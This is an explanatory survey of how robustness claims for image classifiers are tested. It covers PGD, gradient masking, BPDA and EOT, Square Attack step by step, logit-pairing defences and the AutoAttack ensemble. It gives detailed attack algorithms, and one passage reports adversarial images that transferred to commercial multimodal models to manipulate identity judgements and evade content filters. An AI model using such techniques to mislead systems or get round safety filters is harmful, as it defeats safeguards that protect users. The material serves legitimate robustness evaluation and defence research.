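# Testing defences against adversarial examples with attack ensembles and Square Attack

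## What a robustness figure claims and how it can mislead

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case in which a network correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat", but labels it "bus" after a small, specific change to the pixel values. People often cannot tell the two pictures apart.

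Researchers have proposed many defences, which are ways of building or training a classifier so that such changes stop working. They usually report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack inflates it. Two checks on such figures are now standard. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack of the same name, which needs only the model's output scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Square Attack.

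### The limit on the attacker

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The limit on the size of the change is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring that size.

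The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. This budget lets the attacker move each colour value up or down by at most 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

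The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits all the changes combined. With ε = 0.5, another common CIFAR-10 setting, the attacker could change one colour value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged, or change all 3,072 values by only about 0.009 each, a little over two steps out of 255. A robust accuracy under one norm is therefore not comparable with a figure under the other.

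For an image x with true class y, Andriushchenko and colleagues count x̂ as adversarial if the model gives its highest score at x̂ to a class other than y, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm, and x̂ is still an image, with every value between 0 and 1. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them because the definition is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

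### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly requires determining whether any allowed change to each image causes an error, which is usually intractable, so researchers run an attack instead. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the attack alone.

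Further attacks can therefore only move inputs from "still correct" to "broken", so the robust accuracy measured with any finite set of attacks is an upper bound on the true value for those inputs.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In its ℓ∞ form it repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.
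- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Computing it requires the model's internals, so PGD is a white-box attack.
- The sign function discards the size of each slope and keeps its direction. Every value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount.
- α is the step size.
- Proj is the projection. It clips any value that has strayed beyond the budget, or outside the range of a valid image, back to the nearest permitted value.

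PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well. Their method is adversarial training: at each stage of training, an attack alters the training images, and the model then learns from the altered versions. Formally, they look for model parameters θ that solve

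min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training chooses model weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause within a perturbation budget. PGD (projected gradient descent) approximates that highest loss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven PGD steps to train on CIFAR-10, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale.

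Their results also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The trained model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same budget for every attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have overstated the model's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

### When the gradient is useless

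More steps do not help if the gradient carries no information. For example, suppose a toy model takes a single number x between 0 and 1, rounds it down to the nearest tenth, and answers "cat" if the result is below 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. If the loss for the label "cat" is the rounded value, its plot against x is a staircase. The loss is flat from 0.4 to just under 0.5, jumps at 0.5, and is then flat again.

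Suppose the input is 0.42, the right answer is "cat" and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.32 to 0.52. The value 0.51 is an adversarial example, and trying it would show the loss rising from 0.4 to 0.5 and the answer changing. But the slope is zero at 0.42, as it is everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD moves according to the sign of the slope, so it stays at 0.42, and the evaluator records the input as robust. A random start has a one in ten chance of landing beyond the jump, because a tenth of the allowed range lies there. With thousands of input values, the chance is usually far smaller.

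This is gradient masking, where a gradient attack fails because the model's gradients are useless to it, even though adversarial examples exist. The gradients don't have to be zero; they may also point in unhelpful directions or change at random from one run to the next.

### What the attacker can see

One way to detect this is to run attacks that don't use gradients. Brendel and colleagues sort attacks into four levels by the information each attack uses.

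Gradient-based attacks such as PGD need access to the model's internals. Score-based attacks submit inputs and read the model's score for every class. Square Attack is a score-based attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Decision-based attacks use only the model's final answer. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves step by step towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the model classify the image correctly.

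In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target. This can work because an image that fools one model often fools another. Transfer attacks remain a practical problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against publicly available image encoders and found that the altered images also misled commercial systems whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In their tests of identity manipulation and of evading content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

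Score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks all count as black-box attacks, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later benchmark, divides the field along the same lines.

Attacks that need less access to a model can also fail when the model is not robust. Brendel and colleagues point out that random elements inside a model can disrupt attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, and that training on adversarial examples from other models can stop transfer attacks. Neither measure necessarily makes the model robust in general. Comparing attacks can therefore be more informative than any single result. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with less access can do, so white-box attacks should perform at least as well. Carlini and colleagues regard a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as strong evidence of gradient masking, and they advise examining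 the images where this happens.

### Counting input by input

An evaluator who has run several attacks can combine their results correctly or incorrectly. For example, if a model correctly classifies ten images before any attack, attack A might make it misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B might make it misclassify images 3 to 6.

| | Broken images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
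| Attack B alone | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| A and B, input by input | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

The lower of the two separate figures, 60%, is too high, because the evaluator has working adversarial examples for six of the ten images. The correct procedure is to take the worst outcome for each image and then average over the images. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, but note that in practice the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. When Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, the strongest of their four attacks left a robust accuracy of 31.19%, and the four together left 29.35%.

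A set of attacks combined in this way is an attack ensemble. A model ensemble is a kind of defence in which several classifiers vote or average their scores. AutoAttack is an attack ensemble and mostly a white-box test, since three of its four attacks use gradients and only Square Attack is black-box.

### How such tests became necessary

By 2018 it was standard practice to test defences against iterative gradient attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six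 of these completely and the seventh partially, in each case under the original paper's threat model.

Some of the seven closely resembled the staircase. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the value leave the row unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, steps included, but replaces the steps with a smooth function, in this case a ramp, when computing the gradient. If the component to be replaced is a filter that barely changes the image, the substitute can simply be "output equals input". The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many iterations of the attack.

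The attack that Buckman and colleagues designed for their own defence left a thermometer-encoded model with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (roughly 8/255), but BPDA reduced it to 0%. BPDA also cut the accuracy of a version with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that the study measured for adversarial training alone. The original results contained a warning sign, since a black-box attack using adversarial examples transferred from another model had reduced that version's accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack had.

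Other defences used randomness to obscure their gradients. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. A gradient from one random run gives little information about the next run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many runs before each attack step. With EOT, the accuracy dropped to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times out of ten.

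"Completely" is a slight overstatement, because the six broken methods kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and one of them had been proposed as a detector of adversarial examples rather than as a defence. Defense-GAN, which was partially broken, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training.

Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines next, in February 2019. They recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, as well as at least one gradient-free attack and one decision-based attack. They also list quick tests of whether an attack works. For example, doubling the number of steps should not make it succeed on more inputs, and a large enough budget should make it succeed on every input. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, so if a model still appears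 to beat random guessing at that budget, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as proof of robustness, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item.

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the evaluation guidelines could overstate the robustness of their defences. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that needs no retuning for each new defence, and tried to provide one with AutoAttack. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new defences now came with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose to study, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

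## Square Attack and the defences it exposed on its own

Andriushchenko and colleagues published Square Attack before it became part of AutoAttack, and several of the models they tried it on proved far less robust than PGD tests had indicated. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, which is a form of random search, a method Rastrigin introduced in 1963.

### The ℓ∞ attack step by step

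The attack tries to lower the margin loss, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class:

L(x̂) = f_y(x̂) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x̂)

Here f_k(x̂) is the model's score for class k. If a photograph of a cat scores 3.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for the runner-up, "dog", the loss is 0.7. Once the loss is negative, the model has misclassified the image. (PGD's cross-entropy loss runs the other way, so PGD tries to raise it.)

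The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colour channels by +ε or −ε, choosing the sign at random.
2. Choose a square of side h at a random position inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and add +2ε or −2ε to that channel throughout the square.
4. Clip every value back into the budget and into the range from 0 to 1.
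5. Submit the new image to the model. Keep the change if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

A query is one submission of an image to the model, so each round costs one query.

Because the shift in step 3 is doubled, the clipping in step 4 leaves every value at one end of its allowed range, except where the original was close to 0 or 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the stripes have moved a red value from 0.50 to 0.55. If the square's sign is minus, the value drops by 0.10 to 0.45, the lowest the budget allows. If the sign is plus, the value rises to 0.65 and the clipping returns it to 0.55. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed, as earlier researchers had, that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have values at the ends of their allowed ranges.

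None of these steps needs the loss to have a slope. In the earlier example of a model that rounds its input, PGD stayed at 0.42 because the loss was flat there. Square Attack would begin at either 0.32 or 0.52, and 0.52 is already an adversarial example.

Square Attack calculates the side of its square from p, the fraction of the image that the square should cover. For an image w pixels wide and high, the side h is √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With w = 224, a common input size, and p = 0.05, the area is 0.05 × 50,176 ≈ 2,509 pixels and the side is 50. The attack starts with large squares to make coarse progress, then shrinks them to refine the result. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, which reduces the side from 50 to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and finally 3.

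### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 budget, all the changes draw on one total, so the attacker cannot push every value to its limit. At each step, Square Attack therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other.

ℓ2 norms add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If two windows that don't overlap hold perturbations of norm 0.3 and 0.4 in one colour channel, erasing the second allows the first to grow to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 without changing the total. The attack also reuses any budget that earlier clipping left unspent. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the new perturbation always has norm exactly ε before the final clipping to valid pixel values.

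The attack adds a pattern with two adjacent peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, rather than a flat square, because ℓ2 perturbations that fool networks tend to concentrate large changes in a few places. It starts from a five-by-five grid of these patterns.

### Why squares

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results. An attacker who doesn't know the weights of an s × s filter must alter all s² pixels beneath it to cause the largest possible change at that position. An attacker who can alter only k pixels should therefore choose a shape that contains as many complete filter positions as possible.

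Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the best shape is as close to a square as k allows. Let a be the square root of k rounded down, b be k/a rounded down, and r = k − ab be the pixels left over. The largest possible number of complete positions is then

N* = (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0)

A 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle in 14, and a 2 × 18 strip in none, though each shape has 36 pixels.

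This argument gives only an upper limit on the change in the first layer. A single-coloured square reaches that limit only when all the filter's weights have the same sign. Andriushchenko and colleagues present the result as intuition. To check whether the attack depends on ordinary filters, they ran it on three networks with dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they read. The attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on all three, using between 48 and 86 queries on average.

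Square Attack uses a single sign per colour channel for a similar reason, since neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. Suppose the slope of the loss is the same at all 2,500 pixels of a 50 × 50 square, so that changing each pixel shifts the loss by one unit. If all the pixels move in the same direction, the loss shifts by 2,500 units, and the direction is right half the time. If each pixel's sign is chosen independently, most of the effects cancel, and the total shift is typically about √2,500, or 50 units.

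### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. It assumes that the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change abruptly, and that the search may roam over the whole space without a perturbation budget. The random updates δ must average to zero and satisfy two conditions, in which γ is the step size and C and C̃ are positive constants:

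E‖δ‖² ≤ γ²C

E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ C̃γ‖v‖ for every direction v

The first condition limits the size of the updates. The second requires them, on average, to have some component along every direction, so that the search does not miss any. If both hold and the step size shrinks suitably, the smallest expected gradient norm over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T. The search thus approaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be an adversarial example.

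The updates in the actual attack break the second condition. For example, if a 2 × 2 square has a single sign and the entries of a direction v alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard, two of the four products of their entries are positive and two are negative, so they cancel wherever the square lands. A variant that draws a separate sign for every pixel meets the condition but is slower. The smoothness requirement also excludes networks built with the common ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the attack that people run, and the evidence for that attack comes from experiments.

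### Which choices matter

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice by attacking ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The network was trained normally and had no defence. The attack was limited to ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ and 10,000 queries per image. Every variant of the attack succeeded on every image, so they differed only in how many queries they needed.

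| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for everything | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
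| Square | One per channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square reduces queries the most, and sharing a sign within each channel then roughly halves the average. The stripes help mostly with easy images, since they cut the median from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73. The exact value of p matters less, as the average stayed below 140 queries for every value that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried between 0.0125 and 0.4. Ten runs with different random seeds gave an average of 72, with a standard deviation of 2.

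Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, looked for improvements to Square Attack and found little. Placing sixteen squares per step instead of one raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 78 to 194. One alternative schedule for shrinking the squares saved a few queries on two networks but needed more on a third. Wang's baseline schedule differed slightly from the published one because it included an extra halving after 500 rounds.

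### Queries against rival attacks

Square Attack's closest competitor was SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. It tries to recover only the signs of the gradient, which are usually enough for an attack. It guesses a sign for every input value, flips all the signs at once, and keeps the flip if the model's loss doesn't fall. It then does the same for each half of the values in turn, then each quarter, and so on. Bandits, an older attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, estimates the gradient from differences in the loss and carries its estimate from one step to the next.

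Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the three on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the share of images on which the attack failed and the average number of queries when it succeeded.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 queries | 1.4%, 727 queries | 2.0%, 394 queries |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 queries | 0.1%, 129 queries | 0.3%, 95 queries |
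| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 queries | 0.0%, 73 queries | 0.0%, 31 queries |

SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. On VGG-16 the median for Square Attack was one query, so the stripes alone often fooled the network. Wang obtained nearly the same averages for Square Attack (217, 78 and 31) but worse ones for Bandits. The difference in the Bandits results may come from an image-scaling error in the Bandits code, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had corrected and Wang does not mention correcting.

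A budget of 0.05 produces visible changes. At 4/255, where the changes are imperceptible, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for ResNet-50, but it needed 652 queries on average. For Inception v3, the failure rate rose to 5.4%.

The ℓ2 version has a weaker record. On Inception v3 it failed on 7.1% of images and averaged 1,100 queries, against 651 for SimBA, an attack that tries one small fixed change after another. SimBA's average is low partly because it leaves out the 35.5% of images on which SimBA failed. On images where Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. But in targeted ℓ2 attacks, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, more often than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA (25.5%).

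All of these networks were undefended, and PGD breaks undefended networks easily. Query counts matter to someone attacking a commercial service, but models on which PGD does badly are more relevant for checking a robustness figure.

### A digit classifier under the other norm

One such model is the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, to resist adversarial ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under ℓ2, where Tramèr and Boneh had already found that gradient masking makes PGD ineffective. Each black-box attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. They ran PGD from 1, 10 or 100 random starts and counted an image as broken if any start succeeded.

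| Attack | Robust accuracy at ε = 2.0 | At ε = 2.5 | At ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, one run of PGD gives a robust accuracy of 69.2%. A hundred starts lower this to 36.0%, and it is still falling between the tenth and the hundredth. One run of Square Attack lowers it to 2.4%.

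SignHunter failed because it changes every pixel by the same amount, so it must divide an ℓ2 budget evenly among them. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the largest equal change at ε = 2.5 is 2.5/√784, or about 0.09 per pixel. The model had learned to withstand changes of 0.3 to every pixel. Square Attack concentrates its budget in a few places, where the changes can be much larger.

This result shows that the ℓ2 evaluation with PGD failed, but it does not refute Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞ figure. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defence claims, although they consider results outside it useful.

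### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed two defences that need little computation, but both failed under the norm they were meant for. The paper's main method, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar logits (raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) to an image and its adversarial version.

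Clean logit pairing dispenses with the adversarial versions. It splits each batch of m ordinary training images into random pairs, which usually belong to different classes, and penalises differences between their logits:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ · (2/m) · (sum over pairs of the squared distance between the two sets of logits)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues had included this version only to separate the effect of pairing from that of adversarial training, and its apparent robustness surprised them. They guessed that it prevented overconfidence by keeping the logits small. Logit squeezing builds on that guess by penalising the size of the logits directly. Both methods also add random noise to the training images.

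These penalties were attractive because they add almost no training time, whereas adversarial training with a k-step attack multiplies it by roughly k. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% robust accuracy for logit squeezing under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 93.2% for a form of adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

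Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) re-examined these claims in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. No models of the two kinds that take less computation to train were publicly available, so they trained their own. They plotted the loss over small two-dimensional slices of the space around test images. The loss surface of these models often had many peaks, and an attack that climbs the nearest peak can get stuck before it reaches a point that fools the network.

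The remedy was a better-tuned PGD with many random starts. On the logit-squeezed MNIST model, the default settings (40 steps of size 0.01) left accuracy at 70.6%. More and larger steps reduced it to 39.0%, and 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%. Under the same sequence of attacks, an adversarially trained model fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%, so the stronger attack did not defeat every model. Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss for each of the 10,000 starts on individual images. For some images, only a lucky start pushed the loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above that value, the true class has a probability below one tenth, so another of the ten classes must have a higher one.

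Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack once on the same models, with 20,000 queries per image. The main comparison is in the last two columns of the table below.

| Model | PGD, default, 1 start | PGD, tuned, 1 start | PGD, tuned, many starts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
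| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

The budgets are ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and "many" means 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

Square Attack did better than the full PGD search on one of the four models and worse on the other three, but it needs much less computation. For a single image, 10,000 PGD starts of 200 steps can take two million gradient computations, while Square Attack uses 20,000 queries and no gradients. This saving matters much less on CIFAR-10, where a single well-tuned PGD run did about as well as Square Attack. PGD's default settings were the main problem on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST the choice of starting point mattered too.

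Other score-based attacks were less effective. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing scores at randomly shifted inputs, left the logit-squeezed MNIST model with 54.1% accuracy. SignHunter left it with 65.7% and Bandits with 37.3%. Attacks that don't use the model's internals can still try to follow the gradient of the loss, so they can get stuck at the same local maxima.

The main method in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* resisted attack better on small images. Without any other adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST against an attack with 10,000 starts, about the same as ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues had claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack, but Mosbach and colleagues note that Engstrom and others reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way to 0.6%.

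*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) still defended logit squeezing, reporting two checks on a CIFAR-10 model. PGD with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero, and extra random starts stopped helping after nine. Neither check rules out masking. An attack can find adversarial examples far from the image and miss those nearby, and on some of Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST images, successful starts were too rare to find in nine tries. However, their MNIST result doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 model was weak, because that model was trained with different settings.

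Square Attack also broke Lin, Jiang and Jiang's post-averaging defence, which averages a network's outputs over random points on several spheres around the input. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but Square Attack reduced it to 15.8% and 0.4%, respectively.

### Where gradient attacks already work well

On models that are robust under their own threat model, the differences are much smaller. Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, this time under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 it was trained for. Many researchers had attacked this model with no limit on computation, and the best white-box result had reduced its accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. It needed 50 separate runs of up to 20,000 queries each to come that close, a total of up to a million queries per image.

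On a second MNIST model, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to a record low of 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier white-box attack. It also beat the gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's later tests of AutoAttack.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

If Square Attack finds an adversarial example for an image and PGD finds none under the same budget, PGD has failed on that image despite having more information. Anyone can verify the adversarial example by running the model on it, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of gradient masking.

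The comparison doesn't show why PGD failed or how badly the defence is affected. The TRADES model lost 0.75 percentage points and still classified more than nine in ten images correctly. Random search will sometimes find an adversarial example that another search missed, but Carlini and colleagues expect this for very few images when the gradient attack works properly. Differences like 88.4% against 15.8% suggest a systematic problem such as masked gradients, although unsuitable attack settings can also cause them. Both contributed in the logit-squeezing case. Athalye and colleagues list two related signs of masking: a single-step attack outperforms an iterative one, or random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. They caution that such signs may not identify every case.

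PGD should beat the black-box attack, but this result doesn't show that the PGD evaluation is sound, because the two attacks may both have done badly. On the MNIST model under ℓ2 at ε = 2.5, an evaluator who ran PGD once and used SignHunter as the black-box check would have measured robust accuracies of 69.2% under PGD and 94.9% under SignHunter. Nothing would have looked wrong, yet the true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%. Kannan and colleagues had similar reassurance for logit squeezing. Their black-box test used adversarial examples transferred from another model and left 96.8% accuracy, compared with 86.4% under PGD.

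Square Attack can fail in this way too, because it depends on small improvements in the score. If a defence rounds its scores to one decimal place, a square that would have lowered the margin from 0.70 to 0.68 leaves it at 0.7, so the attack discards the square. Rounding also stops PGD, as in the staircase example. Both attacks can then give a high robust accuracy even though neither has tested the model. Randomness in a model's answers can also mislead an attack that compares scores, which may keep a change that raises the margin or discard one that lowers it. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common kind that defeats gradient-free attacks.

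## How the AutoAttack ensemble is built

PGD and Square Attack fail on different models, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with different weaknesses. They fixed all the settings so that nobody has to tune them for a new defence. The standard version runs the attacks in this order:

| Attack | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong answer within the budget | One run of 100 steps |
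| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | A chosen wrong answer within the budget | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong answer | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong answer within the budget, using scores alone | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, which saves time and still produces the input-by-input count described earlier.

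### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein found three faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and its results depend heavily on the value chosen. It does not adjust to the number of steps available, so the loss usually levels off early and the remaining steps achieve little. It also does not adjust to whether the loss is rising.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Each update has two parts:

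zₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + η · d )

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Here η is the current step size and d is the step direction. Under ℓ∞, d is the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. Under ℓ2, it is the gradient rescaled to length 1.

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second adds momentum by combining three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move. Suppose a colour value has just risen from 0.49 to 0.50, and the PGD step would raise it by another 0.02. The new value is 0.50 + 0.015 + 0.0025 = 0.5175. If the value had instead just fallen from 0.51 to 0.50, the new value would be 0.5125. Momentum therefore makes reversals smaller, which matters most early on, when the steps are large.

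The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the range that an ℓ∞ budget allows each value. Auto-PGD reviews it at checkpoints, which are fractions p of the total number of steps:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch gives the attack time to explore before it settles on one area. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

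1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss to avoid a halving under condition 1. Condition 2 catches an attack that is cycling. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then drops back to where it began, exactly 75% of the steps succeed, but the attack makes no overall progress.

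After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint up to step 93, the step size shrinks from 2ε to ε/64. At ε = 8/255, that is from 16 colour levels to an eighth of one level.

The checkpoints also adjust the attack to the number of steps allowed. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes at step 220 instead of step 22. The loss rises more slowly than in a short run, but it ends higher.

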